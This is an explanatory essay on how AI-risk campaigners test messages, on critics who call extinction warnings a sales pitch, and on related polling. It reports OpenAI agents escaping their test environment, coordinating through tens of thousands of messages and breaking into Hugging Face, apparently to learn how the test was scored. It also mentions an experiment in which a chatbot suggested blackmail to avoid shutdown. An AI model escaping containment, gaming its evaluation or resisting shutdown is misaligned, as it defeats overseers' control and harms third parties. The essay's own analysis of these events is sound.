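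Seismic proposes starting with concerns people already have and letting the resulting laws spread to larger dangers. A law prompted by chatbot suicides might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, all of which could later help against catastrophic risks. Seismic compares this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause. It calls the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and warns that campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots. The claim that laws would spread this way is therefore still a guess, unlike the ranking of the messages.

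### Later tests

Extinction also scored low in a British trial. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research organisation, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* says the organisation had planned to measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index presumably sets the highest-scoring harm at 100 and scores the others relative to it, so the 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

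The two larger tests therefore gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs. Messages about jobs ranked first in America but well behind those about the environment in Britain. The tests used different questions, and Seismic tested no messages about the environment. Campaigners would have to test messages again in each country to know what works there.

The forum post cites two events in support of the trial. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But these numbers are hard to compare, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The petition also targeted a local decision that the town could reverse, and no campaign can offer that to people who fear superintelligence.

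The post adds that, according to Seismic, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues say such concern has held steady at around 60%, which is hard to reconcile with Seismic's figures. The polls may have asked different questions, so neither result is good evidence of a trend.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for people who want to talk about catastrophe. It covers two rounds of tests with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

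In August the script instead described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both sides. This fits Seismic's view that people need a concrete example, but not its conclusion that campaigners should avoid the subject.

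The evidence is weaker than it sounds because Engagious published no group sizes or scores, and the August script changed in other ways, such as including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The researchers also tested an optimistic script for the other side, but they described it as full of weak arguments, so a stronger one might have done better.

One finding from July supports starting with everyday concerns. Participants backed six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants only those measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction. But everyday concerns such as electricity bills are unlikely to persuade people to support the worldwide halt that MIRI proposes.

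All these tests may already be out of date. They came before Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, which reached over 100 million accounts on X, according to Fortune (2026). People who have heard about extinction from Coxon and about Hugging Face from the news may respond differently from those who first heard of either in a survey.

### Ng's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks that some groups use such tests to manufacture fear. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their intellectual honesty. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study, probably Social Change Lab's, in which messages about extinction largely failed while those about warfare and the environment did better, and he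 expects a flood of messages on those two subjects.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, had complained earlier that AI safety groups test messages to spread fear, according to a summary of her view in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The summary also reports that the groups found "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Using both phrases is not necessarily deceptive, since a speaker may sincerely believe that AI will be both. It is deceptive if Republicans who saw a leaflet written for Democrats would realise that the campaign had hidden its real concern from them.

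Ng's objection is strongest where the winning message is wrong. He says people already think data centres do far more environmental damage than they do. If so, a campaign that chose the environment because it scored 100 would be spreading a mistake that the test could not detect. He fears a repeat of nuclear power, where he says exaggerated fears stopped construction and caused millions of deaths from air pollution.

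But Ng agrees that job losses are tragic, that AI-enabled warfare is alarming, and that children's welfare deserves great care, so raising these subjects can't in itself be propaganda. He also infers the campaigners' motives from their choice of topic, but a group that talks about extinction one year and jobs the next may believe in both dangers. Ng himself considers an argument's merits and whether the people making it are consistent or "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". That practice is more useful than labelling the messages propaganda.

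### Telling more people about extinction

The campaign group ControlAI still focuses on extinction but has changed how it reaches people. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". On this view, extinction messages have failed to create a movement because most people have never heard the argument. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science series SciShow drew 1.8 million.

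These numbers show that the group can reach people, but not that it persuades them. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he himself leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Miotti's diagnosis also resembles the deficit model. The Harvard talk gives his diagnosis some support, because the newcomers in the audience changed their views most, but that audience was self-selected.

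Seismic's test can't show which account is right, because respondents saw only a short message about extinction. A better test would randomly assign people to watch the whole SciShow episode or an unrelated one, then invite them a month later to sign a petition. If the first group signed more often, that would support Miotti's diagnosis. If that group understood the argument but signed no more often, that would support Seismic's.

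Competition for views can also distort a message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which referred to a real detail in Anthropic's paper. Someone who sees only the title won't know that the scenario was invented and nobody died.

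### Everyday concerns as a way in

Some campaigners think that people who talk about jobs or surveillance are already talking about losing control. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that these issues are "symptoms" of a small group of investors and executives gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them. He thinks people who fear extinction are describing the same problem. Akshyae Singh, who trains creators to talk about AI, says his parents can understand the catastrophic risks when somebody explains them in ordinary language.

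McCoy's link between job loss and dangerous AI is honest if the speaker believes it, and it has some basis, since a company that nobody can stop from replacing its workers may also be free to build a dangerous system. But the speaker still has to explain how one leads to the other, because an obedient AI could take every job without threatening anyone's life, and a company that treats its workers well could build an uncontrollable one.

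Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that the explanation will never come. He expects that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will eventually drop existential risk, because data centre bans and child safety laws attract more supporters. McCoy answers that Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and that people who stay out of politics will have no influence on it.

### A test for honest use

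Campaigners can separate honest testing from the kind that Ng objects to by asking whether, if the message had polled badly, they would still say it and defend it when the subject came up. They would not have to print it on every poster. They can reasonably use polls to choose which of their beliefs to mention first, or which example makes a belief clear, but they should not use them to decide what they claim to believe.

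A woman who has worried for years about both jobs and extinction passes if she leads with jobs because they tested well. A man who took up the water use of data centres the week after it topped an index fails, unless he has since studied the subject and would keep worrying about it even if the next poll ranked it last. Telling the Hugging Face story passes easily, because anyone who feared that AI might escape human control had a reason to mention the break-in, regardless of how it did in focus groups.

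A comment on *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* is a clear case of failure. The commenter proposed telling people that uncontrolled AI research leads to dictatorship, because the outcome the commenter actually expected, that the AI would depose the dictator, was "a hard sell". The commenter asked whether anyone needed to be convinced of that outcome.

Outsiders can't see what a campaign would have said if a poll had come out differently, but they can check what it said before the poll, whether it drops a subject that stops persuading people, and whether it corrects a popular claim that turns out to be wrong. Ng's check for consistency covers much of this.

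The test also misses omissions. A speaker can pass by sincerely caring about children and chatbots while hiding that extinction frightens them far more. Soares asks whether speakers have said what they think the central problem is, which catches this omission. Sherman recommends indirect approaches, but he told Transformer plainly that his primary concern is existential risk. A parent who joins him over chatbots and asks what worries him most should get the same answer.

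## The claim that warnings about AI are a sales pitch

Andrew Ng accuses campaigners of spreading whichever fears test well. In the autumn of 2026, other critics made a similar accusation against AI developers, saying that their warnings of extinction help to sell their products. These critics argued that a company is boasting about its product's power when it calls the product dangerous enough to end the world. The dispute followed a hack in July and a resignation in September.

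### The hack and the resignation

In July, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

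METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, which The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes as the stage when a model absorbs vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In the same thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, he said that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down,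 but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He said today's models posed little risk, but he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making such a system pursue the goals people intend.

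### Extinction as advertising

Emily Bender had made the charge in the spring. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks companies point to a future disaster so that people won't look at the environmental damage and exploited labour behind AI today.

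Other writers have applied the charge to Coxon and his colleagues. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling people how important their work is and how much money it deserves. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a more careful case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. He jokes that an AI able to end civilisation could certainly answer your work emails. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market debuts, and that investors who pay such prices expect the most powerful technology in history.

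In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry has set the terms of the debate. In his account, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and those men now seem to believe it. Journalists assume that the people who make AI know best, so few asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball wants critics to challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

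Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and that he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That is good evidence that he meant what he said and wasn't lying to raise Anthropic's value. But it doesn't rebut Serazio, since a sincere warning can still attract customers, or Ball, since it can also be mistaken.

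Serazio's own research raises a difficulty for his argument. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other commercials he mentions show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction helped sell AI to consumers, some company would presumably have used it in a commercial. Fear might still work on investors, whom these commercials aren't aimed at.

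Stephen Messer, an optimist, makes the same charge in *The death of humanity* (2026), published in Fortune. He writes that everyone selling the story of extinction "is selling you something", and that "the most magical age in human history" is coming. A story about a magical age can also sell AI, probably better than a story about the end of the world. Seymour agrees with Messer that the warnings are a sales pitch, but thinks AI is already doing real damage. A reader therefore can't tell from their agreement about motives which of them is right about AI.

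### The complaint about neglected risks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, doesn't think Coxon was advertising anything. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that many people at these companies sincerely fear extinction, but objects that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the real harms of AI worse. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), Reed Albergotti similarly warns that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss risks such as economic or social upheaval.

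This complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if Coxon had no financial interest in AI, his warning could take up television time that might have gone to job losses. This is the same as the distraction claim, and the experiments with headlines found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

Marcus also says, much as Serazio does, that whenever "doomers" warn that AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more". But the success of ChatGPT is still a simpler explanation for the investment.

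In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who called language models world-changing helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on the models. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic so hard when Dario Amodei refused to let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control. He suggests that an official who hears that a technology could end the world may decide to get it first, in which case the warning would have the opposite of its intended effect.

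### Two replies

Yudkowsky and Soares answered the charge in the online supplement to their book, on a page called *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say that nobody can find out how a superintelligence would behave by arguing about executives' schemes, and that the danger could be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable. They add that they and other researchers gave these warnings years before the companies existed, and that they advised Sam Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI.

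They also say that AI companies often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but left out the threat to humanity's existence. This is evidence against the view that executives talk about extinction whenever they have an audience. It is consistent with the theory that executives frighten investors and reassure legislators, but that theory needs its own evidence.

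The other reply is that the warnings make poor marketing. In his newsletter Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz argues that they invite hearings and pauses just when AI companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. "If it’s a marketing attempt, it’s a massive failure," he writes. He acknowledges that people who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

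GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* argues instead that AI companies may benefit from encouraging a slowdown, because they are short of money and struggling to build data centres fast enough. This is possible, but if critics treat both speeding up and slowing down as self-interest, companies have no way to prove they are sincere. A clearer sign of sincerity would be whether a company supports binding limits that would still apply after its data centres were ready.

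Polls taken after Coxon's resignation suggest that the warnings did not make AI popular. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Another question found that 39% thought AI was harming society, up from 36% in August, though chance could explain a rise that small.

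But Kantrowitz may overestimate how much the warnings will hurt the companies. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and had technology leaders sign a document promising to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If the warnings lead only to voluntary promises, a company could gain a reputation for power with little harm to its business.

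### When a speaker's motive matters

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about any argument that a listener can check. Suppose an executive argues that AI agents will be hard to control because training rewards them for reaching goals, regardless of how they reach them. A listener can check this against how training works and what agents have done. Owning a billion dollars of shares would not make the executive's argument any better or worse.

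Motive matters when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has alarming private evidence about its models, and then an employee warns the public. Assume an employee with nothing to gain would give this warning 80% of the time if the company had such evidence and 10% of the time if it did not. After the warning, the chance that the company has the evidence rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%.

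If the employee instead profits from frightening people, and so would give the warning 60% of the time even if the evidence was reassuring, the chance rises from 20% to only 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%. The motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but it is a mistake to conclude from the motive that AI is safe, because even a worthless warning would leave the chance at 20%.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this when they say that questions about money "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs". These questions matter more to most people, who will never read a company's internal results or a technical paper and can judge most of what they hear about AI only by whether they trust the speaker.

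The weight of a warning also depends on what the speaker is in a position to know. Marcus, who calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, thinks Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Coxon witnessed this firsthand, and Hubinger confirmed his account. But their testimony doesn't show that the belief is true. Marcus says that technical staff have no special knowledge of how the wider world works, including how wars are fought, and that none of them has explained convincingly how a superintelligence would kill everyone. This objection doesn't depend on whether they are paid.

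Critics often ask why people who fear extinction keep building AI, and take their continued work as a sign that the fear isn't sincere. Coxon answered that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic believed they had to develop the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. That reasoning may be foolish or self-serving, but people can believe it sincerely. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February when it dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

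A speaker's past predictions may be a better guide to whether a warning is true than the speaker's motive. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) writes that he once agreed with people who called AI a con, but changed his mind because they kept making wrong predictions while the alarmed experts kept being right. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". These summaries contradict each other, and scoring a list of dated predictions from each side could settle much of the disagreement. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

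### Incident reports as evidence

Some of the most alarming stories about AI come from the companies that make it, and a reader can check them only if someone else has seen the evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated. The story came from the system card, a document about the model's training and failures that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4. The card left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. The article suggests that a company might volunteer such a story because it is "the best advertising money can’t buy".

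The charge that warnings are a sales pitch is useful when a company says its AI acted alone. A company that gains from making its AI seem powerful has a reason to leave out the human help. Before accepting the claim, a reader should ask what people did. The answer might or might not make the story less frightening, but the reader needs it to judge the story.

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because readers don't have to trust OpenAI about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and had no obvious reason to advertise them. METR then examined what the agents had done. OpenAI did not make up the episode, though it may still have described it in a flattering way.

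People who accept that the attack happened disagree about what it shows. Kantrowitz calls it a glimpse of how AI might one day treat people as obstacles. A TechCentral.ie columnist, in *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, calls the attack extremely bad but blames weak security and agents that were imitating hacker games. The columnist says the swarm had not achieved sentience.

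The point about security is a good one. Breaking into a badly protected company takes less skill, so the attack may show less about the agents' abilities than the headlines implied. But the attack also raised a question about control, because weak security at Hugging Face does not explain why OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. Software can also do serious harm without being sentient, as when a computer virus shuts down a hospital.

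The attack therefore supports the claim that companies cannot yet reliably keep AI agents within the limits they set. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI will kill everyone, which also requires that future systems be far more capable, that companies still cannot control them, and that nobody can stop them in time.

### Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger's estimate is harder to check than the attack. He gave no calculation with it, and Kantrowitz says such figures are guesswork that percentages make "seem math-based". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to late-night dorm talk and asks where the numbers come from when employees describe themselves as under 10%, over 10% or above 50%. It also criticises people on the left who reflexively dismiss the warnings as a scare tactic, because that response fits too easily with what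 they already think of the industry.

Nobody can check the reasoning behind the 10%, so a listener has only Hubinger's word and may fairly consider his motives. He works for a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public. His statement that today's models pose little risk is also convenient for the company, because it makes the current products sound safe and the future ones powerful. But he also says that the company has no plan for making its main product safe, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

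An estimate of the risk from AI isn't more reliable just because the person giving it has no commercial motive. In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said "Maybe, like, 15 percent" when asked about the chance that AI would kill everyone. She had no AI company to promote, but she was guessing too. The main weakness of the 10% estimate is that it has no known method behind it, and critics who focus on who profits from it may miss this.

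Hubinger wrote that he "personally" put the risk above 10%, but the summary at the top of The Korea Times' article attributed the estimate to Anthropic. The article itself correctly gave it as his own. A reader who saw only the summary would think that the company had studied the question and reached a figure. They would give it too much weight if they trusted Anthropic, and might dismiss it as corporate publicity if they didn't.

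### Whether the public thinks AI is exaggerated

If the warnings had led people to overrate AI, surveys might show it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) includes the closest question to one about exaggeration. In June 2025, Pew asked Americans to think about everything they had heard or read about AI, and 21% thought people had made it a bigger deal than it really is, 36% a smaller deal, and 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Men were more likely than women to answer "bigger" (26% against 17%), but the share was 21% among both Republicans and Democrats.

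The question didn't mention media coverage or danger. People could have answered "bigger" because they think companies overpromise on productivity or because they think extinction is a fantasy. The survey was also done more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, so the 21% figure doesn't measure reactions to Coxon's warning.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that the result had surprised her. She saw so many headlines about AI each day that she felt "a little saturated", and had thought the public might too. She took the low figure as a sign that people think there is something real behind the talk. She also said that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This supports Ball's view that old stories about intelligent machines shape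 how people hear the warnings, but it complicates his claim that the AI industry imposed the story, because both films are older than OpenAI and Anthropic.

*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 22% agreed that systems such as ChatGPT can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 26% agreed that they can tell true from false. Almost half thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The survey did not ask about exaggeration, but many Americans seem to consider AI dangerous without being impressed by it, which is not what one would expect from Serazio's joke about work emails.

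An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported by The Pulse of NH, supports the same conclusion. In the poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but Republicans were more likely to see a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier. Party loyalties may explain part of this, but if fear of extinction made AI seem more useful, Democrats should have expected more from it than Republicans did.

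The same poll bears on the charge that warnings make people overlook other harms:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A month after Coxon's warning, extinction came last of the five. The poll cannot show whether the warning lowered the other figures, but it shows that most people had not forgotten about hacking or jobs. Wording also matters a good deal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a danger without thinking the risk is high, so the 73% and the 33% may reflect much the same opinion.
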